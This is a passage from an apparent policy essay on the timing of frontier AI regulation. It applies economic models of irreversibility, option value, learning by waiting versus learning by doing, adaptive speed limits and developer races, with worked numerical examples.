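Publishing a frontier AI model's weights, like developing the valley, cannot be undone. A developer that keeps the weights private this year can still publish them next year. But because much of the harm from publishing too soon would fall on other people, the developer may publish when society would be better off if it waited.

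### Sunk costs and lasting damage

The land example leaves out the cost of the rule itself. A rule against pollution usually makes companies spend money they cannot recover, but pollution can also do lasting damage. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, shows that the first irreversibility is a reason to wait and the second is a reason to act early. He calls avoiding the damage a "sunk benefit" of early action.

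In his example, factories emit 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year, and each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year. A policy costing $2 billion would end the emissions permanently. In ten years, everyone will learn whether the annual damage per ton will be $10 or $30 from then on, which are equally likely. The discount rate is 4 per cent, and 2 per cent of the pollutant disappears each year. The policy would avoid damage worth $2.5 billion, so adopting it today passes the usual cost-benefit test, with a net benefit of $500 million. But waiting ten years, and then adopting it only if the damage is high, has an expected net benefit $87 million larger.

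Small changes reverse this result. If only 1 per cent of the pollutant disappears each year, half of it remains after about 70 years instead of 35, and acting now is better by $162 million. Acting now is also better, by $98 million, if the pollutant disappears at the original rate but the government can recover 90 per cent of the policy's cost by cancelling it after ten years. With these numbers, recovering a little over three quarters of the cost would be enough. So early action is easier to justify when the damage is harder to undo or when more of the policy's cost can be recovered.

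A government can also adopt part of a policy now, and whether that is better than waiting depends on how much the first steps cost. In one case, Pindyck lets the government choose how far to cut emissions, with each further ton costing more to eliminate than the last. If the first ton costs $4,000, waiting is better by $68 million. If it costs $1,000, acting now is better by $76 million, and the best immediate policy eliminates about 60 per cent of emissions.

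His most surprising finding is that greater uncertainty can strengthen the case for waiting, even when it makes the worst case worse. Suppose the damage per ton will turn out to be either $0 or $40, instead of $10 or $30. The average is the same, but the advantage of waiting rises from $87 million to $506 million. A government that waits can still adopt the policy if the damage is high, so the main benefit of waiting is that it avoids wasting $2 billion if the damage is low. The size of the later harm dropped out of the calculation in the testing bill example for the same reason.

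In Pindyck's model, uncertainty about the damage is a reason to wait, which is a problem for people who argue that AI needs early rules because nobody knows how bad its effects could be. But this result depends on the government still being able to act after the ten-year delay. The model assumes that the damage during the delay is known and gradual, and that the policy works as well at the end as at the beginning. A sudden disaster during the delay would break both assumptions.

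*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, an earlier paper by Pindyck (1998), lets the government adopt a policy at any time. Without uncertainty, the government should adopt it when the damage reaches $16 per ton. If the damage typically moves by 20 per cent a year, the government should wait until it reaches $32, and if it moves by 40 per cent, until almost $60. When the amount of pollution is uncertain instead, the government should act at about 13 million tons if 2 per cent of the pollution disappears each year, but at under 7 million if none does.

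In all the models in that paper, more uncertainty means more delay, though the effect is weaker when the damage lasts longer. Pindyck notes that this result depends on the policy being irreversible. He thinks it often is, and gives the Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution, as an example. Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, observes that the irreversibility of policy often outweighs that of environmental damage. But this observation is based on particular models with particular numbers. Theory alone can't determine in advance which irreversibility will matter more. That depends on how long the harm lasts and how much of the rule's cost can be recovered, both of which have to be measured.

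### When learning does not favour caution

Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved the irreversibility effect for simple cases, such as an all-or-nothing choice. It is less certain when people can choose how much to invest and when today's choice affects what later choices are worth.

*Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) describes an exception that Larry Epstein found in 1980. A person divides her wealth between spending and saving over three periods. The return on her later savings is uncertain, but she will learn it before she decides how much to save in period 2. Saving more in period 1 keeps her options open, because she cannot save money she has already spent. So the irreversibility effect implies that she should save more in period 1 if she expects to learn more.

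A saver who strongly prefers steady spending will save less now if she expects better information later. The information will help her divide what is left between the two later periods, so she expects to be better off in them and can spend more now. Similarly, a society that expects to become much better at handling a risk might reasonably accept more of it today.

Charles Kolstad found that the effect of expected learning on early policy also depends on whether the policy's cost is sunk. In his model, as Pindyck reports, a government makes two decisions about a permanent pollutant and learns about the damage in between. Faster learning means the government should allow less pollution at first if the policy has no sunk cost, but the effect can go either way if at least part of the cost is sunk. Both sides of a debate about AI rules can therefore argue from the expectation that we will know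 more soon.

Narain and colleagues think economists have exaggerated these exceptions. They trace Epstein's savings result to the person's strong preference for steady spending, and they point out that the standard way of valuing an investment simply adds up its benefits over time. They also re-examine another of his examples, in which a company must choose its machinery now but can hire workers after it learns the price of its product. Expecting to learn more leads the company to choose the more flexible factory, the one that leaves it free to produce a little or a lot. That factory is smaller if workers can easily replace machines and larger if they can't.

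*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* gives a simpler test. The effect holds if information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility. That condition is plausible for most decisions about AI, but it doesn't determine which choice is more flexible. Keeping the AI industry small is not always the cautious choice. A country that bans frontier development can lift the ban later, but by then it may have lost the engineers who could have tested foreign models.

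Finally, waiting may not bring the information regulators are waiting for. In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, Charlier considers cases in which a decision-maker can learn only by making an irreversible commitment, such as releasing genetically modified organisms. The irreversibility effect can then disappear, because the decision-maker no longer learns by being cautious.

### Two changes to the worked example

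In the worked example, parliament should wait, on the assumptions that a later rule would be as cheap and effective as an early one and that no disaster would happen in the meantime. Relaxing either assumption can remove the advantage of waiting.

Entrenchment can reduce the value of waiting. Suppose that by period 2 so many users depend on untested models that a late rule costs 150 instead of 100 and prevents only 80 per cent of the period-2 harm, which is 200 out of 250. Waiting is then worth 0.4 × (200 − 150) = 20, the same as acting now. The higher cost and the lower effectiveness each take 20 off the original value of 60.

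The probability needed to justify acting now falls as well. Let the late rule cost C′ and prevent a share s of the later harm. Parliament should act now if

p > C / (h₁ + (1 − s)h₂ + C′).

Here that is 100/(50 + 50 + 150), or 0.4, compared with 2/3 before.

The formula now includes the size of the later harm, because a late rule cannot prevent all of it. If the period-2 harm is 2,500 instead of 250, acting now is worth 920 and waiting is worth only 740, so the size of the later harm becomes a reason to act early.

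Severe entrenchment removes the option to regulate later. If a late rule would prevent less than 60 per cent of the period-2 harm, it would save less than the 150 it costs, and parliament would never adopt it. Parliament is then choosing between regulating now and never regulating, so the usual cost-benefit test applies again and parliament should act now if the probability is above 1/3.

The second change restores the original late rule and adds a possible catastrophe. Suppose that if the risk is serious, there is a 2 per cent chance of an extra loss of 5,000 during period 1, which the early rule would prevent. The overall chance of this loss is only 0.8 per cent, but it reduces the value of waiting by 0.4 × 0.02 × 5,000 = 40. Waiting is again worth 60 − 40 = 20, and the probability needed to justify acting now is again 0.4.

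| Version of the example | Value of acting now | Value of waiting | Act now if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 60 | 2/3 |
| Late rule costs more and prevents less | 20 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Possible catastrophe during the wait | 20 | 20 | 0.4 |

Parliament could investigate entrenchment by asking how many hospitals use the models, what it would cost them to switch, and how much of the harm a late rule would miss. The 2 per cent is much harder to check. Waiting is worth 40 if the true figure is 1 per cent and −20 if it is 4 per cent, so parliament should wait in the first case and act in the second. Few experts could say which figure is closer to the truth for an event that has never happened.

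A large possible loss justifies an early rule only if the rule would make that loss less likely, and a test for one kind of danger may do nothing about another. If the testing bill would prevent only half of these disasters, acting now is worth nothing and waiting is still worth 20.

### A crisis that comes before the law

In Fagan and Khan's 2018 working paper, a crisis may come at any time and becomes more likely as time passes. A law reduces the damage only if it is already in force when the crisis comes. But a law also costs money, and lawmakers save interest by putting off the expense.

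The best time to regulate depends on the saving from delay and the expected loss if a crisis comes first. Suppose a law costs 100, would prevent 600 in losses in a crisis, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. Postponing the law for a year saves 5. If the crisis comes during that year, lawmakers lose the 600 but never pay the 100, so they are 500 worse off. They should therefore act once the chance of a crisis in the coming year is above 1 per cent. Acting can be justified even if a crisis is unlikely, as long as the expected loss from waiting another year is greater than the saving.

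In the model, the private precautions that an early date encourages also make the crisis less likely. If the law came later, lawmakers would have to promise more protection under it to encourage the same precautions. Fagan and Khan compare this to insurance, where people will pay a higher premium only for a larger payout. However, generous protection also leads people to take fewer precautions of their own, because they expect the government to limit their losses.

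Acting too early is also a mistake in the model, because lawmakers may build a sea wall in the wrong place or at the wrong height, or find that they did not need one. The paper concludes that lawmakers can be patient if what citizens do makes little difference. For frontier AI, this strengthens the case for early rules that help other people prepare, such as a duty to warn hospitals when a new model is good at breaking into computer systems. However, the paper is an unfinished draft and does not estimate the size of any of these effects.

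### The precautionary principle

All these calculations need probabilities, which may not exist for an unprecedented harm. The precautionary principle, which comes mainly from environmental law, is meant for such cases. Under its usual form, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone preventive measures if the harm could be serious and delay could make it irreversible.

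Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that this principle already obliges states to regulate the risk that AI could cause human extinction. They treat it as a general principle of international law and combine it with states' duty to protect the right to life. They acknowledge that scientists disagree about the probability of extinction and that most experts who warn of it do not claim the probability is high. In their view, states must regulate the risk as long as nobody can rule it out.

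That may be enough to show that governments should act, but not how much they should do. A duty to take precautions could mean funding research, requiring tests or banning a whole class of models. These differ enormously in cost, but the lack of certainty is the same for all of them.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, has been a prominent critic of the strong form of the precautionary principle, which would require action against any possible harm. He argues that, taken literally, it gives no guidance because regulating and failing to regulate both create risks, so it would forbid both. Banning a new medicine, for example, prevents its side effects but lets patients die of the disease it could have treated.

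Cass Sunstein rejects the strong precautionary principle but defends two narrower versions of it. The first covers irreversible harm. When a government is unsure how likely such a loss is, it should be willing to pay something to keep the ability to prevent it, much as an investor pays for an option. This turns Arrow and Fisher's argument into a rule for regulators. The second covers catastrophic harm, and says governments should pay special attention to the worst outcomes even if they can't reliably estimate their probabilities. Both versions still require governments to consider the precaution's costs and the new risks it creates.

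The legal scholar Noam Kolt similarly proposes that cost-benefit analysis of AI regulation should give greater weight to worst-case outcomes. In the worked example, if parliament counted the possible loss of 5,000 at twice its size, the probability needed to justify acting now would fall from 0.4 to about 0.29. Choosing the extra weight requires a judgement about how much caution is right, which evidence alone cannot settle.

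The main reply to these principles is that lost benefits can be irreversible too. If a testing rule delays a model that would have helped find a drug, the patients who die in the meantime cannot be brought back. Sunstein accepts that losses can be irreversible on both sides, and Pindyck makes the same point about money with sunk costs. In either changed version of the worked example, an early rule that also destroyed benefits worth 25 would raise the probability needed from 0.4 to 0.5.

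The reply is correct, and it means that nobody can settle the argument just by calling a harm irreversible, because size and duration also matter. A one-year delay usually deprives society of about a year of a model's benefits. That loss is serious but limited, since the later benefits still arrive. A pandemic started with the help of a model, or a permanent loss of control over AI systems, would not end when the rule took effect. This difference favours precaution where such outcomes are plausible and the delay is short. The case for precaution is much weaker when a rule could stop a useful technology for decades.

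Precaution also involves more than expecting to learn about a risk. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) wrote about risks that build up over time, such as those from carbon dioxide, which stays in the air for about 120 years, and asbestos, whose danger seems to depend on how long people are exposed. With such risks, what people do before they understand the danger adds to the later harm. Dependence on AI may build up in the same way, but the harm from a single misuse of a model need not.

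### How reversible the steps in frontier AI are

These arguments apply differently to different decisions about frontier AI, because some are much easier to undo than others.

Publishing a powerful model's weights is the hardest step to undo. The developer can delete its own copy, and a government can ban further distribution. Hospitals and established companies would probably comply, but the people most likely to misuse the model are the least likely to delete their copies. They can retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot switch it off. Publishing a weak model is just as irreversible, but there may never be a reason to regret it.

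A rule that makes developers wait a year before publishing a model's weights is much easier to undo than publication. If the tests find no problems, the developer can publish when the year ends. Researchers and small companies lose a year's use of the model, which may set them back, particularly if they cannot afford the alternatives. Still, this case most resembles Arrow and Fisher's valley, so it is where option value most clearly supports early restraint.

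A licensing agency, which would decide who may build or release frontier models, is easier to undo in law than in practice. Parliament can abolish it with one vote, but by then licensed companies may have spent heavily on compliance and come to value the agency for keeping competitors out. Companies that gave up because they could not get a licence will not come back just because the law has changed. Pindyck notes that policies have political sunk costs, since they are hard to adopt and hard to change once in place. An agency has more of these costs than most rules because its staff and licence holders both have reasons to defend it.

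A developer can fairly easily withdraw a model hosted on its own servers until customers come to depend on it. Withdrawal does not undo harm that users have already done or take back software they have written with the model, and if someone steals the weights, the developer loses control of the model. Still, a permanent licensing system may be harder to reverse than the release of a new hosted model, so option value could favour waiting to regulate. That changes if many customers are about to build essential services on the model, or if it could do catastrophic harm before anyone noticed.

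A duty to disclose test results is the easiest of these to undo. If it proves useless, parliament can repeal it and companies can stop writing the reports, having lost mostly staff time. But published information cannot be made secret again, so a law might require companies to send some details only to a regulator, such as a detailed account of how a model helped testers make a dangerous pathogen. Because little of the cost of a disclosure duty is sunk, parliament needs much less evidence to adopt one than a binding rule.

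## How knowledge about the risks arrives

In the worked example, parliament knows by the end of period 1 whether the risk is serious. In practice, parliament may wait and still not know. Suppose it learns the truth in period 1 only with probability r. If it learns the truth, waiting is worth 60, as before. If it doesn't, it still puts the probability of serious risk at 0.4 in period 2. A rule would then be worth 0.4 × 250 − 100 = 0, so parliament gains nothing whether it acts or not. Waiting is therefore worth 60r, which is more than the 20 from acting now only if r is above 1/3.

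The threshold is the same if only bad news can arrive. Suppose a serious risk shows itself in period 1 with probability r, while a harmless one never produces any news. Parliament then makes the rule only after bad news, and waiting is worth 0.4 × r × (250 − 100), which is 60r again. If r is 1/2, a period without news only lowers the probability of a serious risk from 0.4 to 0.25, so a parliament that then drops the bill will be wrong one time in four.

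Failing to learn does less damage than failing to find the votes. If the period-2 harm is 2,500, a parliament that has learned nothing will still make the rule in period 2, because the rule is worth 900 even at the old probability. Waiting is then worth 900 + 60r, against 920 for acting now, and r still has to exceed only 1/3. The same harm was a strong reason to act early when the doubt was about the votes. More generally, if parliament would make the rule in period 2 without further evidence, it should wait now if

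r × (1 − p) × C > p × h₁.

The value of r depends on where knowledge comes from. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish *learning by waiting*, where knowledge arrives as time passes whatever the scale of use, from *learning by doing*, where it arrives only as people scale the technology up or use it more widely. Before a model leaves the laboratory, researchers can find out whether it can give instructions for making a pathogen, but not what happens to schools when most pupils have a chatbot write their essays.

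The difference matters most when parliament considers keeping the models off the market while it waits. Suppose it can suspend their use for period 1. The suspension would prevent an expected harm of 20 in that period, but users would lose benefits worth 10.

| Policy in period 1 | Value if knowledge comes with time | Value if knowledge comes only with use |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the models on sale | 60 | 60 |
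| Suspend them | 70 | 10 |

If knowledge comes with time, suspension is the best choice, because parliament learns just as much and avoids the harm. If knowledge comes only with use, a parliament that chooses suspension learns nothing by period 2 and would have done better to pass the testing bill at once.

### Learning by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that knowledge about the risks comes with time. In their model, each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, such as disinformation, mass unemployment or AI-aided cyberattacks. They call this discovery a disaster. Once it happens, every sector still using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's quality, on the assumption that a more capable system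 does more harm when people misuse it. Most sectors would then be better off switching back to the old technology, but some cannot.

Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming at all, and suppose that if one is coming, it arrives at a rate of λ per year. While nothing happens, people gradually become more confident:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, applied to a run of years without a disaster. The odds of a disaster therefore shrink at the rate λ. If μ starts at 20 per cent and λ is 0.05, so that a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, μ falls to about 13 per cent after 10 years without one, 8 per cent after 20 and 3 per cent after 40.

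A sector should switch to the new technology when the gain from using it this year exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster:

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)].

Here Qₙ and Qₒ are the quality of the new and old technologies, gₙ and gₒ are their growth rates, α measures how well the new one suits the sector, and ρ is the discount rate. The left side is the extra output. On the right, μλη is the chance per year that a disaster traps the sector, where η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket is a trapped sector's permanent loss, which consists of the old technology's output and damage, δ, that is greater than the new technology's output.

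Sectors with little to lose should adopt the technology first, and the others should follow as confidence grows. Under mild assumptions, adoption starts slowly and then speeds up.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a discount rate of 4 per cent and an old technology that grows at 2 per cent. The new technology starts out equally good and grows at either 2.6 or 3.8 per cent. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back, and μ and λ start at the values above. They chose 20 per cent by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they wanted to include lesser misuses. Full adoption should take about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one.

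For example, after 20 quiet years at the lower rate, the new technology produces about 13 per cent more than the old. A sector whose damage would equal its output should switch, because its expected loss is about 11 per cent of the old technology's output. If the damage would be three times output, the sector should wait, because the expected loss is about 44 per cent.

A faster-growing technology should spread more slowly because the damage grows along with the technology, and because a short delay matters little when the benefits will keep growing for so long. If a trapped sector suffers damage of 1 this year and the damage grows at 2.6 per cent a year, the total at a 4 per cent discount rate is worth 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71, in today's money. If the damage grows at 3.8 per cent, the total is worth 500.

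The result depends heavily on the discount rate. If the rate is 5 per cent instead of 4, the 500 falls to 83. The paper's formula then gives full adoption after about 36 years for the slower technology and about 32 for the faster one, reversing the order. The result also assumes that a trapped sector stays trapped for ever, and it applies only where the damage would exceed the new technology's output. Where the damage would be smaller, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

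The bigger problem is the assumption that people learn about the risks without using the technology. Under Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, no sector should use the new technology for about the first 18 years at the lower growth rate. During that time μ falls from 20 to 9 per cent, although nobody has tried the technology. They say they assume this for simplicity, and argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. This is reasonable for cyberattacks, which researchers can stage in a laboratory, but much less so for mass unemployment, because people would learn almost nothing about the technology's effect on jobs during 18 years without it.

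The paper's case for regulation does not depend on this assumption. Private firms switch too early because they bear only part of the damage. In one variant, firms count only the square root of the damage, so a firm that would cause damage of 4 acts as if it were 2. Under the paper's formula, these firms finish adopting roughly 12 years too early at the lower growth rate and 19 years too early at the higher one.

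A tax equal to the expected damage that each firm ignores would correct this, but the regulator would have to know the damage in every sector. A uniform tax would slow adoption without changing the order in which sectors adopt. The order matters because the most harmful uses may be the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. They therefore suggest letting low-damage sectors adopt freely and keeping the new technology out of the others until a set date.

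### Learning by doing

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, replied that their case for delay depends on how people learn about harms. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he calls the kind of learning they assume "lab learning" and compares it with a case in which harms come to light only when people use the technology.

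His model has two periods. Full use of AI brings a benefit b in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. The probability that use in period 1 reveals the harm equals the share of potential users who have adopted, so society is sure to learn the truth if everyone adopts and learns nothing if nobody does.

Suppose the benefit is 10, the damage is 20, the probability of harm is 0.6 and society does not discount the future. Period 1 then has an expected value of 10 − 12 = −2. But full use also reveals whether AI is harmful. If it is safe, which has a probability of 0.4, society keeps using it in period 2 and gains another 10. This adds 4 to the expected value, bringing the total to 2. Society should therefore adopt AI despite the expected loss in period 1, provided it can withdraw it afterwards.

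In general, if society gives period 2 a weight of β relative to period 1, it should adopt fully when the probability of harm is below

(1 + β)b / (d + βb).

(Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but his derivation gives a plus.) In the example, this threshold is 2/3. Without learning, it would be b/d, or 1/2.

If society cannot reverse adoption, early use both reveals any harm and makes it permanent. The table uses Gans's model with the same numbers to show at which probabilities of harm society should adopt AI in period 1.

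| How harm comes to light | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| It stays hidden | Below 0.5 | Below 0.5 |
| A laboratory detects it half the time | Below 0.5 | Below 0.4 |
| Only use reveals it | Below 0.67 | Fully below 0.33, partly up to about 0.55 |

Learning by doing speeds up adoption only in particular circumstances. When adoption is reversible, learning by doing changes the decision for people who put the probability that AI is harmful on balance between 0.5 and 0.67. Optimists would have adopted fully anyway. When adoption is irreversible, learning by doing makes optimists more cautious, because they would rather start with partial use and expand later. It encourages pessimists to try the technology only if they put the probability of harm between 0.5 and about 0.55. The draft puts the upper limit at 0.6, but it does not compare partial adoption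 with no adoption, and no adoption is better above about 0.55.

The argument for haste is strong only if society can withdraw AI once the harm appears, an ability Collingridge thought people lose as a technology spreads. If wider use reveals more about the risks but also entrenches the technology further, the second column of the table is misleading and the third is closer to the truth. Gans also assumes that damage is proportional to use, which leaves out the possibility that a single misuse causes a catastrophe.

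Gans also makes learning proportional to use, which favours a full release over a small trial. In practice, a trial may reveal almost as much. Suppose that in the worked example, a trial with a tenth of the usual customers would reveal the truth with probability 0.9. It would prevent nine tenths of the period-1 harm, an expected saving of 18, but the excluded customers would lose benefits worth 9. The trial would be worth 0.9 × 60 + 18 − 9 = 63, compared with 60 for leaving the models on sale and 10 for suspending them.

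*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) proposes that a regulator first decide whether to allow a system's immediate release or require a limited trial, then use the results to approve or withdraw it. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* similarly recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause in development.

Trials are less useful for effects that depend on many people using AI at once. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's article, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers among the harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. Gans adds that a trial can overstate or understate harm. Generative AI may demotivate students at first and later give them new, personalised ways to learn, while a new social media algorithm may look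 harmless until most people use it. He thinks laboratory tests work best when the process being studied behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as with drugs or building materials.

He also finds that preparing for harm can partly replace learning about it. If a country can limit the damage from AI, for example through cybersecurity, it loses less by letting people use the technology, but it also gains less from discovering the harm early. When adoption is reversible, this smaller gain from early discovery weakens the extra reason to adopt quickly.

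### A cap that moves with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo combine both kinds of learning in one model. In each period, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology, and can never scale back down. Scaling further increases society's gains if the technology is good and its losses if the technology is bad. The firm learns which it is from scaling up and from the passage of time, and it knows at least as much as the regulator. But it is more eager to take risks than society is, because it ignores some of the harm or captures an outsized share of the gains.

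Of the many taxes, subsidies and limits a regulator could use, Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on the scale of the technology in each period. The cap can rise but never fall, and its level depends on what the regulator has learned from the scale already reached and the time that has passed. The firm pays nothing if it stays within the cap and faces an infinite penalty if it exceeds it. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information.

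Their first theorem is that no other policy gives society a better guaranteed result. The guarantee holds regardless of what the firm learns privately or how risk-seeking it is.

No policy can guarantee more, because the firm may know exactly what the regulator knows, and then the best possible result is the path the regulator would have chosen itself. The harder part of the proof is to show that the cap always achieves at least this much.

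Suppose a good technology is worth 10 to society, a bad one does 20 in harm, and the firm counts only half of that harm. Society should go ahead if the probability that the technology is bad is below 1/3, while the firm wants to go ahead if it is below 1/2. The regulator thinks the probability is 0.3 and allows the firm to proceed, expecting a gain of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the firm then runs a private test that raises the probability to 0.6, it will hold back voluntarily, which spares society an expected loss of 8.

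If the test raises the probability only to 0.4, the firm will go ahead, although society would prefer it to stop. But the regulator's estimate of 0.3 was already an average over everything the test might find. Society therefore does as well as the regulator expected if the firm would go ahead whatever it found, and better if some findings would make it stop. A firm may also stay below the cap to see what the next period brings. Koh and Sanguanmoo show, working backwards from the last period, that society benefits from this caution too, because it keeps the scale low in case bad news arrives.

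The second theorem is about whether the regulator will keep to the policy. A policy is *time-consistent* if, whatever has happened so far, the regulator cannot replace the rest of it with one that is at least as good in every case and better in some. When the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy that gives the guarantee.

The proof first shows that any policy with the guarantee must have the same cap. The policy also can't charge a firm more for reaching the cap than for stopping short, since that could deter the firm from scaling up a good technology. The only remaining alternatives to a plain cap are policies that reward the firm for getting closer to it. But a reward tempts a firm with private bad news to continue, so the regulator would later want to remove it. This rules out every policy except a cap with no payments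 below it.

This weakens the case for the taxes on use that Acemoglu and Lensman propose, at least if the regulator knows little about the firm. Guerreiro and colleagues are also sceptical of taxes, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what each one expects.

Koh and Sanguanmoo add that a speed limit can also allow time to make a technology safer, for instance through safety research or new laws. In their model, a bad technology can become good at some rate, which may be lower when the technology is already large. Both theorems still hold, but the cap must account for this possibility.

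### What the cap requires

The regulator must be able to observe the scale of the technology, which in the model is a single number. For frontier AI, it could be the number of users, the computing power that developers use for training, or the range of actions that an AI model may take without supervision. A cap on one of these does not limit the others. For example, a developer with a cap on its number of customers can still use a more powerful AI model inside its own company.

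Enforcement is an even stronger assumption, because no real penalty is infinite. If a firm can exceed the cap by paying a finite charge, Koh and Sanguanmoo's proof implies that a sufficiently risk-seeking firm will do so, and society may end up with less than the guarantee. The theorems therefore don't cover a fine that large developers could treat as a business expense, or a cap that applies in only one country.

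The assumption that a technology is either good or bad is also too simple for AI. An AI system may be useful to a million people but harmful when installed in every bank, or good for medicine but bad for computer security. In the model, once the regulator knows the truth, it should either scale the technology up as far as possible or keep it as small as possible, so it never has a reason to stop permanently in between. A single cap also cannot treat hospitals differently from banks, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman's restrictions can.

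It is often reasonable to assume that the firm is more eager than society, but a developer that fears ruinous lawsuits may hold back a model that would do more good than harm. The assumption that scaling up is irreversible fits published weights better than hosted models. A regulator that applied it to hosted models would set the cap too low.

Finally, the guarantee depends on the regulator's initial beliefs. A regulator that starts with the wrong probability will put the cap in the wrong place, and it cannot use the theorems to detect the mistake. Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge that they leave open where the limits should be, who should decide, and how to monitor and enforce them.

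### Limits on deployment and limits on development

A government can limit how widely people use existing models or limit the development of more powerful ones. The testing bill limits deployment, because developers need approval to release a model but not to train one. In 2023 an open letter called on laboratories to limit development by pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months.

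Acemoglu and Lensman's model supports limits on deployment but does not cover slowing research. In the model, the new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, and the only decision is which sectors may use it and when. The model implies that limiting deployment alone has a drawback, because a sector that waits ten years will start with a more capable system, and the damage will be greater if something goes wrong.

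Gans's argument is stronger against limits on deployment, which stop people from learning through use, than against a pause in development, which lets them keep learning from existing models. If harms appear only in use, a government could therefore let existing models spread while it delays their successors. How much it learned about the successors would depend on how similar they were to existing models, and it would not discover failures that only a more powerful model can produce.

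Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, makes a separate argument against banning research. He considers two competing versions of a technology, either of which may prove harmful. Society can fund both as a precaution, so that it can switch if one turns out badly. It can also put more research into the leading version until its benefits exceed the harm it may cause. In his model, a harmful technology becomes worth using only after a second successful round of research.

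He concludes that bans on research or adoption can cause large losses, and that making companies liable for harm often works better. His central case assumes, however, that better technology does not cause more damage. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows in proportion to quality, so further research cannot make the benefits outgrow the harm. The choice between these assumptions matters more for limits on development than anything else in the two models. Which assumption is right probably depends on the risk, since a better model may make fewer mistakes in medical advice but also be more useful to a hacker.

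Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap can apply to either deployment or development. A cap on deployment lets laboratories go on testing more powerful models, but only a cap on development helps if a model is dangerous before its release, for instance because someone might steal it.

They regard the 2023 letter as premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm by June 2026, when they wrote, and because continued scaling had taught people a great deal. The point about learning by doing is fair. But the absence of a disaster does not prove that the risk was small. In the worked example, a quiet period still leaves a one-in-four chance that the risk is serious.

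### Races between developers

Koh and Sanguanmoo's model has only one firm, and Acemoglu and Lensman's has one per sector, so neither includes firms that hurry because they fear a rival. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preprint marked "preliminary and incomplete", models a race between two firms. Each is developing an AI model that gets better and safer with time, and the first to release wins more than half of the market.

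Suppose quality after t years is 1 − e^(−0.5t), where 1 is the maximum, firms discount income at 10 per cent a year, and the first to release wins 60 per cent of the market. A firm with no rival would wait about 3.6 years and release a model with 83 per cent of the maximum quality. In a race, by Qi's formula, firms would release after about 1.1 years, at 44 per cent. Both firms would be better off if both waited longer, but neither can trust the other to wait.

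As an example of the problem, Qi cites Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. The company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, argued that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on.

In Qi's model, a minimum quality standard solves the problem of rushed releases, because a firm gains nothing by hurrying if it cannot release an AI system until the system is good enough. But Qi assumes that better systems do less harm, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman assume the opposite. If extra development time makes a system more capable without making it safer, a standard for general quality would not help. The standard would have to measure safety, and Qi points out that the European Union has struggled to write technical standards of this kind.

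Qi claims that a mandatory waiting period makes matters worse. Under this rule, a firm must announce that its model is finished and then wait for a fixed time, during which it cannot improve the model. Qi concludes that firms would announce earlier by the length of the wait, so the public would get worse models on the same date as they would without the rule.

The payoffs in the paper do not seem to support this. A fixed wait delays the leader's and the follower's income equally, so it does not change how attractive leading is relative to following. Firms should therefore announce when they would otherwise have released, and the public should get the same models later.

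In Qi's set-up, a waiting period does not improve the models, because development stops and nobody learns anything while it lasts. The delay is worthwhile only if someone uses the time, for example to test the frozen model and block its release if it fails. A government that only orders a delay is relying on learning by waiting, which developers in a race have little reason to provide.

Racing also weakens the adaptive speed limit, which is appealing partly because a firm with private bad news will stop below the cap. If that firm expects to lose its customers to a rival, it may go up to the cap anyway. Society then gets only what the regulator could have achieved with its own information.

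## What early and late rules cost in earlier technologies

In the worked example, an unnecessary rule wastes its sunk cost of 100, and a rule that comes one period late lets through harm of 50. Earlier technologies give some idea of how large such losses can be and what causes them. But a rule that turned out badly is an argument for waiting only if the fault was in its timing, meaning that lawmakers would have written a better rule after a few more years of evidence. If they could have written a better rule on the day they acted, the fault was in its design.

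### A law for tape recorders

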